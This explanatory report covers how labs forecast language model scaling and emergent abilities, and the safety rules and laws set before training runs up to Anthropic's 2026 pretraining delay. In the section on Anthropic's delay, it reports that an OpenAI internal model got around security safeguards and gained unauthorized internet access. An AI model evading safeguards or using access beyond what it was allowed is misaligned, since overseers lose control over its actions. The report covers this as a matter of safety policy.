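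Liu and colleagues then examined four families of published language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The overlaps did fall roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in width, close to the predicted 1. But labs plan by parameter count, which depends on depth as well as width, and they acknowledged that they could not predict the exponent for parameter count. They also expected depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, a range that includes GPT-3 and most of its successors.

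Liu and Gore (2026) try to derive the scaling exponents in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that layers make similar small corrections and average out one another's errors, so the loss from limited depth falls as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for the amount of training text, from the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model grows more confident, this step produces smaller corrections, so learning slows. Because the two exponents are equal, a lab should increase parameters and text at the same rate, and the loss then falls as C^(−1/6), where C is the training compute.

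| Exponent for | Derived | Fitted to DeepMind's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.33 | 0.34 or 0.35 |
| Text | 0.33 | 0.28 or 0.37 |
| Compute | 0.17 | 0.16 or 0.18 |

This theory matches the large-scale measurements more closely than any other, and its derivation needs no information about the text. But Liu and Gore knew the measurements beforehand, and they call their hypothesis plausible but not fully verified. The experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* are hard to reconcile with that hypothesis. When the researchers replaced English with progressively simpler imitations, the exponent for parameters rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1. However, their transformers had only two layers, and Liu and Gore claim fixed exponents only for large, well-trained models.

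Word frequencies may also matter more than this account allows. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solved a toy model that predicts each token from only the previous one. The model's loss depends on its width, its vocabulary size and how steeply token frequencies fall, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two real text collections.

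### Deriving the exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues came closest to what a lab would want by calculating a scaling exponent without fitting it to the loss curve. They propose that training on more text lets a model use words further back when it predicts the next one. A word fifty tokens back only slightly influences the next word, and a model needs many examples to distinguish that influence from chance.

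They measure two properties of a collection of text. The correlation between tokens n places apart fades as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ) when a reader sees n previous tokens. With P tokens of training text, chance produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). A real correlation stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the model can look back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. Inserting that distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

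avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style models on growing portions of each collection. The fitted exponents overlapped the predicted ranges for up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and for all 8 points on the WikiText curve.

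The assumption about uncertainty is a form of a conjecture that Wolfgang Hilberg made in 1990, and it has independent support. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) finds that, with one standard method of estimating uncertainty, Hilberg's conjecture holds more uniformly than Zipf's law of word frequencies.

But a lab could not yet have planned a large run this way. Given the error margin for WikiText, training on a thousand times as much text could leave from 32% to 45% of the avoidable loss. Measuring γ also requires first training a good model on the text. And the theory covers only the case in which the amount of text alone limits the result, whereas GPT-3's developers had plenty of text and were short of compute.

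The theory suggests where a scaling curve might bend. The power law should fail when the distance a model can usefully look back reaches the longest passage it can read. In WikiText, correlations also fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the slope should change once a model has enough training data to look further back than that. But the models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and nobody has tested the prediction on the trillions of training tokens and very long passages that labs now use.

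### What a lab still has to measure

The 2026 theories also differ on what sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to depend on the text, while Liu and Gore expect 1/3 for almost any text. Ten times as much text would remove 28% of the avoidable loss at the exponent derived for WikiText and 54% at an exponent of 1/3. The theories could both be right, because one describes training limited by scarce text and the other describes training limited by the number of steps. Before using either, a lab would have to know which case its run resembled.

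Rigorous mathematics can't yet settle why scaling works. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that none of the rigorous analyses of scaling covers transformers or attention. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon and thirteen colleagues are much more optimistic about theory in general. But they still count scaling laws among the field's empirical laws, like those of Kepler and Boyle in physics, and list predicting them as an open direction. They credit theory with more practical success in transferring training settings from small models to large ones.

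Even with a correct exponent, labs would still need test runs. Liu and Gore's formulas contain coefficients that a lab must fit, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the cube of the ratio between two of those coefficients. A 10% error in the ratio of coefficients therefore becomes a 33% error in the amount of text per parameter. A lab can also measure an exponent from the small models it uses to fit the coefficients, so the theory would mainly be useful for checking that measurement. If OpenAI had had a well-supported reason in 2020 to expect equal growth in parameters and text, it might have looked for the errors in its smallest experiments.

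No theory yet predicts the unavoidable loss, the level at which a scaling curve must flatten. Labs estimate it by fitting curves to training results, and the estimate is sensitive to the fit. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 nats above this level according to DeepMind's original formula, but only 0.16 above it according to the corrected one.

Particular abilities are harder to explain. The manifold and superposition theories explain the loss, which is an average over all predictions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss might still differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning. Only the theory of separate skills offers a way to predict particular abilities from the training text. Michaud and colleagues propose estimating how often a skill would help to predict that text, and using the frequency to forecast when a model will learn the skill.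 But their method of finding skills starts from tokens that a model already predicts correctly, so it can't identify an ability that no model yet has.

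## 2020–2026: whether capability jumps could be predicted before a run

OpenAI had forecast GPT-3's loss quite accurately, but the forecast did not show how well the model would do arithmetic. Brown and colleagues tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 on arithmetic problems and word puzzles, with solved examples in the prompt. In one puzzle, the model had to recover a word that had random symbols inserted between its letters. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the sizes, with a trivia quiz for comparison.

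| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Removing symbols | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 7.1 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 29.2 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

Among the GPT-3 models, trivia scores rose with each increase in size. Two-digit addition stayed poor up to 6.7 billion parameters and was perfect at 175 billion, while multiplication hardly improved until the largest model. Even that model spelled words backwards correctly only 0.44% of the time. The team found only 17 of its 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating sums from it. Some of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

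Part of the jump may come from a gap in model sizes. Each of the smaller models had two or three times as many parameters as the one before, but the largest had 13 times as many as the second largest. With no models in between, a steep but steady climb would look the same as a sudden leap. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15% of two-digit additions right with no examples, 73% with one example and 56% with many. Anyone forecasting from that model would first have had to decide which score reflected its real ability.

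### Smooth averages and uneven tasks

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, because they can work out what a given improvement will cost. But companies can't foresee which abilities will come with it, including harmful ones. Several of the paper's contributors had helped develop GPT-3 before moving to Anthropic.

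A language model's ability at one task can jump without a noticeable change in its average loss, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to zero, its average loss falls by 0.00003 nats, which is too little to notice on a graph.

Ganguli and colleagues collected other examples. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. A Google model's success rate at writing short programs rose from 6% to 13% when its size doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. They also pointed out that people may not discover an ability until someone happens to ask a model to use it. In their own experiments,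 they were surprised to find that larger language models were better at recommending products or films, although nobody had trained them to do it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these jumps emergent abilities, defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it.

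"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" discusses a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that its design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla and the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also failed. But the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, with much the same design as GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers knew about GPT-3's failure but did not predict that a larger model of the same kind would overcome it.

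In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei counts 67 BIG-bench tasks, about a third of the collection, on which the performance of at least one family of models jumped. PaLM's average score over 58 BIG-bench tasks still rose smoothly, as one would expect if different tasks jump at different model sizes. But Google had trained PaLM in only three sizes, each about eight times as large as the last, which is enough to show that a score was flat and then rose, but not how abruptly it rose.

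*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) showed that benchmark scores do not depend on model size alone. The researchers chose BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM's score had stayed roughly flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and then risen sharply at 540 billion, and others that PaLM still could not do. They then trained the largest PaLM further, using about 0.1% of the original compute. The average score over 21 tasks rose from 64.3% to 67.7%. On one task it rose from 69% to 86%, and on another it fell from 92% to 87%. A forecast based on compute alone would have missed changes this large.

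### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had mostly improved gradually, and that researchers had made the improvement look sudden by the way they marked the answers. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with a single wrong token. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens, then

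chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

This assumes that mistakes are independent of one another, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not quite true. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of each token being right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

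Suppose a model must get all ten parts of an answer right to score, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each part rises from 0.80 to 0.95, it makes an average of 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its score jumps from 11% to 60%. Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. With four options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 5% to 24% still gets no credit.

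Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in capability came from the way they were measured. They asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The largest model seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they marked whole answers, but performance improved steadily with model size when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. They also wrote more test problems and found that even the small models got more right than guessing would explain. The original tests had been too short to show this, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 2,000 problems.

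Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the jumps people had identified on BIG-bench came from exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. These are also the ordinary ways to mark a test, so the figure is weaker evidence that scoring caused the jumps than it seems. Interpreting it would require knowing how many of the tasks with smooth improvement used the same scoring. In a more direct check, they looked at tasks where Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the right answer. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

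Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was less than 1% for models under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, the formula gives per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. This curve is much less abrupt than the original, but its last step is still large. These figures are only a rough guide because GPT-3 doesn't split numbers neatly into digits.

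### What the scoring argument leaves open

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell with model size even among small models whose scores were still flat. But they noted that the falling loss did not predict the size at which scores would rise. They also thought strict scoring could not be the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

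To plan around a smooth rise in p, a lab also needs to know how fast p will rise, which the average loss doesn't show. For p to rise from 0.80 to 0.95, the loss on those tokens has to fall to less than a quarter of its value. If it fell only as fast as the average loss in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a lab would need about 250 million times as many parameters. The loss on arithmetic must therefore have fallen far faster than the average, and a lab would have had to measure it separately to predict that. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the three researchers behind the scoring argument, said the change was "much more predictable than people give it credit for". The computer scientist Tianshi Li replied that the work did not explain how to predict when a score would jump, or which scores would, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*.

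Quanta Magazine also reports Jason Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. This is a good argument about consequences, because someone who wants a sum or a working program, or an attacker who needs code to break into a computer, has little use for an answer that is 90% correct. For these people the jump in fully correct answers is real, even if the underlying improvement is gradual. Partial-credit scores are more useful to forecasters, though, because they start to rise earlier.

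Some jumps also remain under scoring that gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese, over the course of training. The paper measured accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below about the same level.

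A loss threshold like this could help labs forecast capabilities, since they can predict loss quite well. But a lab can locate the threshold only by testing a model that has already crossed it. A company behind the leaders could use their models for this, if it could measure their loss on the same text, but the company with the most capable model has no more advanced model to test.

Chance may also affect whether an ability appears. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The models' scores on longer sums fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The researchers suspected that exact-match scoring had caused this, so they switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found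 two clusters. If very large models behave the same way, even a perfect forecast could give only the odds of an ability appearing, and a lab that trains its largest model once would see only one of the possible outcomes.

The most recent assessment, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reviews research on the internal workings of models. It accepts that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in networks' internal representations. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change inside the model. For planning a run, the scoring argument is still the more useful one because it gives a lab something to measure in small models, though the measurement may not extend to large ones.

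### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI tried this with GPT-4. Besides the loss, it forecast how often the model would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. Its forecast used test models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and this formula:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Suppose a model with a ten-thousandth of the planned compute solves some problem in 0.1% of attempts, and one with a thousandth solves it in 1%. Using natural logarithms, −log(pass rate) is 6.9 for the first model and 4.6 for the second, so ten times the compute multiplies it by two-thirds. At the same ratio, three more tenfold increases reach the planned compute and bring the value down to 1.4, a pass rate of 26%.

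So a skill that looks almost absent can improve along a smooth trend until it works a quarter of the time. The forecast is also sensitive to errors in the smallest model's measured pass rate. If the true rate were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the same calculation would give 36%. It takes thousands of attempts to tell those two rates apart.

OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and said its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI registered the forecasts before training ended, using only information available before it began. They were therefore a fair test of the method, but they don't show that anyone consulted them before committing the machines to the run.

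The method has a more serious limit. OpenAI could include a problem only if each test model solved it at least once in many attempts. The forecast did not cover the 15 hardest problems, which are where one would look for a new ability.

Extrapolating from smaller models can get even the direction of change wrong. OpenAI gave a task called hindsight neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model judges whether a bet was a good decision when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a still worse score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

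To forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Meta first fitted a straight line between training compute and the probability that its test models gave to the right answers, both on logarithmic scales. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the percentage of questions a model gets right, since scores start near the level of guessing and cannot go above 100%. Llama 3 scored only slightly higher than predicted, even though Meta had extended the straight line to nearly 4,000 times the compute of the test runs it used to choose the model's size.

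This forecast was impressive, but its target was comparatively easy. GPT-4 had scored 96% on ARC Challenge more than a year earlier, so a high score was no longer surprising. Meta's test models were also too small to show the upper part of the S-curve, so it added results from its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute. A lab would have no such results to add when forecasting an ability that no existing model has.

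### Newer methods

A lab with too few test models of its own can use results from other people's. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses the published scores of many public models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a lab can place them all on a common scale of ability and see how the score on a particular test changes along it. This requires no new training, but it works only for tests on which a good number of public models already score above chance.

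Forecasts of task scores have a mixed record. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues, who found that only a minority of the scaling laws for task scores extrapolated reliably. It also cites earlier work in which models with almost the same loss performed quite differently on tasks. One accurate forecast, such as Meta's for ARC Challenge, therefore does not show that the same method would work for the next test.

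*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of prediction to the formulas used. Some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so no single curve fits them all. The paper instead describes a neural network trained on the score histories of public models to predict later scores. On 66 tasks its average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-curve. But the network needs the model's earlier scores, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one.

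*Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, addresses the problem of near-zero scores most directly. The researchers gave small models different amounts of help with each question. A model that fails almost every question on its own may answer some with a small hint and more with a large one, and the researchers found that its score rose smoothly with the amount of help. They fitted a formula relating score to hint level and training compute, then used it to predict the largest model's score without hints. The median error was 4.3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the unaided scores missed by 21 points.

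That is a large improvement on the cases that had seemed hopeless, and it weakens the claim that nobody can forecast an ability from models that lack it. But the median error was 4.3 points, so half the forecasts missed by more. The method also requires someone to have written the test and to know what hint would be useful, which is harder for an ability no one has thought of.

### Reinforcement learning and agents

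All these forecasts are less reliable when much of a model's ability comes from training that has not yet begun. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o1. Because models with similar pretraining compute vary so much after later training, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper end of the range of ability at each level of compute, in effect what a developer who did the later training well could expect. This is more useful for safety planning than an average, since a dangerous ability matters even if only the best later training brings it out. But the estimate is based on existing models, and a new reinforcement learning method could raise the upper end.

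The scoring problem is worse for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Under the same formula, an agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but small gains in reliability could still make long tasks possible quite quickly. Progress on single steps would be the natural early sign, but it may be expensive to measure because each attempt can take hours and needs a realistic computer system to work in. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that most existing methods don't help when a forecaster lacks access to a task's environment.

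### Human forecasters

People who forecast AI progress by judgment have mostly underestimated it. In 2022, Chinchilla's MMLU score beat one such forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

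Company leaders' forecasts came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. They had probably seen results from unreleased models, which is a large advantage in short-term forecasting. Their forecasts were off by less than those of people with no product to sell, even though their companies profit from optimism.

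Todd's forecasts show that someone can identify the causes of progress and still misjudge its speed. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all continue to bring gains, and so far they have. But he also estimated what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, and by his own account he underestimated the pace.

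A consistent error in one direction is easier to correct than a random one, so shifting such forecasts upward would be reasonable. But the 18 months were a single stretch of unusually fast progress, and the same correction could fail if spending slowed. These forecasters also had to guess how much compute companies would buy and which methods they would invent. A lab about to start a run knows its own budget and methods, so it should forecast that run better than these forecasters could, although GPT-4.5 still surprised its own developers.

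### The first day of a run

Before a run starts, a lab that has done careful test runs can estimate the final loss well, assuming nothing breaks. It can also forecast scores on existing benchmarks, fairly closely where its small models sometimes succeed and with a wider margin of error where they succeed only with hints. It should record these forecasts before the run, as OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to do, because a forecast chosen for publication afterward is much weaker evidence.

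A small test model's failures don't prove that the full-size model will fail. Suppose a test model with a thousandth of the planned compute attempts a dangerous task 300 times and fails every time. By the usual 95% standard, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%. In the coding example, a 1% rate at that scale became 26% in the full-size model. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and even that would not rule out the kind of jump that remains under gentler scoring.

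More test runs would not help much with some questions. The lab may not yet have chosen the reinforcement learning it will apply after the run, and it can't forecast scores on tests that nobody has written. It will learn more once the run starts, because it can test saved copies of the model every few days and compare the results with the forecast. Until the first copy is saved, any safety rule that depends on what the finished model can do has to rely on a range of possibilities.

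## 2023–2026: safety conditions set before pretraining

The published accounts of GPT-3 and PaLM describe safety work on the finished model or its release. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for gender, racial and religious bias and discussed how people might misuse it, and OpenAI then let outsiders use it only through the company's servers. Google's researchers measured how often PaLM produced toxic text. Neither account records a safety condition that the team had to meet before starting the run. The companies may have had private conditions, but they had little reason at the time to set any. The misuses OpenAI worried about, such as spam and propaganda, required access to the model, so the company could limit them by controlling the release. OpenAI followed the same order with GPT-4, spending about seven months after training testing the model and changing its behavior before releasing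 it.

A model could do harm before its release if someone stole its parameters or if it misbehaved while the company's own staff used it, so controlling the release is not enough. From 2023 on, companies and governments wrote rules that apply earlier, though few apply before a training run begins.

### Company rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels according to how much harm they could do. The company promised to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the compute a lab would have needed to get the same result with its older methods. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a run with twice as many operations as the last tested model has four times the effective compute and needs a test. A run planned at ten times the effective compute of the last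 tested model would need a test about 40% of the way through.

Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute so that training could continue while staff ran them. If a model reached a level for which Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, the company had to pause training. It also had to write the tests for the fourth level before training any model past the point where it reached the third. Because the policy applied during a run and depended on measured abilities, Anthropic could still have started a run that its researchers thought had a 10% chance of crossing into the next level.

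The size of the margin was a judgment, because nobody could rule out a sharp rise in a dangerous ability within a sixfold increase. The policy was still unusually concrete. It set a numerical threshold for when staff had to test the model and stated the consequence if the model failed.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had several competitors. The change showed that a company can withdraw its own rule when it becomes hard to keep.

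The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the lower of the framework's two thresholds, called High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the upper one, called Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.

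The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case that it is safe before releasing it and, for some abilities, before using it widely inside Google. Under the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks therefore apply mainly before release or wide internal use, though OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Read literally, this promise could prevent a run from starting, but all three wrote thresholds that depend mostly on what a model can do, which they learn by testing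 it after training has begun.

### Laws that count operations

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on compute, because a developer can estimate it before training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. GPT-3 took about 3% of that and PaLM about a quarter, while the largest Llama 3 model took nearly four times the threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

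The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 ask developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. They can calculate it from the model's design, with the usual six operations per parameter per token, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A lab planning to train 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, for example, would calculate

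6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

and have two weeks to notify the Commission. It does not have to wait for a reply. The Act then requires it to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. European officials can thus learn about a giant run before it begins, but the run does not need their approval.

The United States briefly had a similar reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations and how they would protect the training from theft. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

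In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required a developer to have protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety plan before starting to train one. None of these conditions required the developer to predict what the model would be able to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

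The law that California passed instead, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its threshold is also 10^26 training operations, and later training counts towards the total. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model, and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to start a training run. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

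In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a government evaluation program before deploying them. Unlike theirs, Amodei's November 2026 proposal would affect the start of training.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start by at least six weeks, until January. It had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would use the delay mainly to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of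 its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

OpenAI had already delayed a run that autumn for a more specific reason. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The fault had already appeared in an existing model, so OpenAI's reason for waiting did not depend on a forecast.

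Outside forecasters expect Anthropic's delay to have little effect, probably mainly because its research and development continued in the meantime. Researchers can keep looking for better methods on smaller models, and the January run can use whatever they find. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

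The same group expects a longer delay from another step Anthropic announced, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, though these are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates measure only delay, but Anthropic postponed the run mainly to fix its security and alignment. If a thief would otherwise have copied the new model, six weeks spent improving security would matter far more than a three-day delay.

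Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the delay was real. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its compute for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that such a public claim, if false, would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward.

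Anthropic released figures four days later that are consistent with the first commenter's suspicion but don't prove it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the figures cover three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above the company's best public model, so Anthropic had a strong new model to work on while it waited. Still, Amodei argued that waiting six weeks was a real sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

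According to Amodei, the company itself decided to wait. Nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause, and no law required a delay, so it could have started on time.

Amodei proposed to change that with legislation. Each time a company began training a new frontier model, it would have to assess the model's risks, including misalignment and theft. The government could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He also proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. Officials could use this second rule to stop a run partway through, but to stop one from starting, they would have to rely on the previous model's abilities or a forecast of the new one's.

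Lifland supports the power to block training, but because the science of risk assessment is so poor, he expects endless disputes about how to use it. He would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Officials could check compliance with such a cap without deciding whether a model that does not yet exist would be safe.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a different plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, or "before each step up", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which Pachocki had recommended eight days earlier.

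The appeal of perplexity is that a lab can forecast it. Take a lab whose latest model has a loss of 0.76, of which its fitted curve treats 0.50 as unavoidable, and suppose that ten times the compute removes 30% of the rest. The forecast for a run ten times as large is then

0.50 + 0.7 × 0.26 ≈ 0.68

If the agreed limit were 0.70, the lab would know before starting that the run was too large, because it could use only about 5.4 times the compute of the last model. If it then found a method that needed half as much compute for the same loss, the allowance would shrink to 2.7 times. A limit set as a number of operations would not change, so the lab could use the full efficiency gain.

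However, the forecast has to be quite precise. If the unavoidable part were 0.55 and everything else stayed the same, the forecast would be just under 0.70, almost exactly at the limit. Labs have forecast losses well, but they estimate the unavoidable part poorly.

Pachocki is concerned about the point when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He expects "further transformative capabilities" there, and says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to this range in roughly five to six months. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to stop at a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to pass some concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that now monitor models by reading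 their written reasoning.

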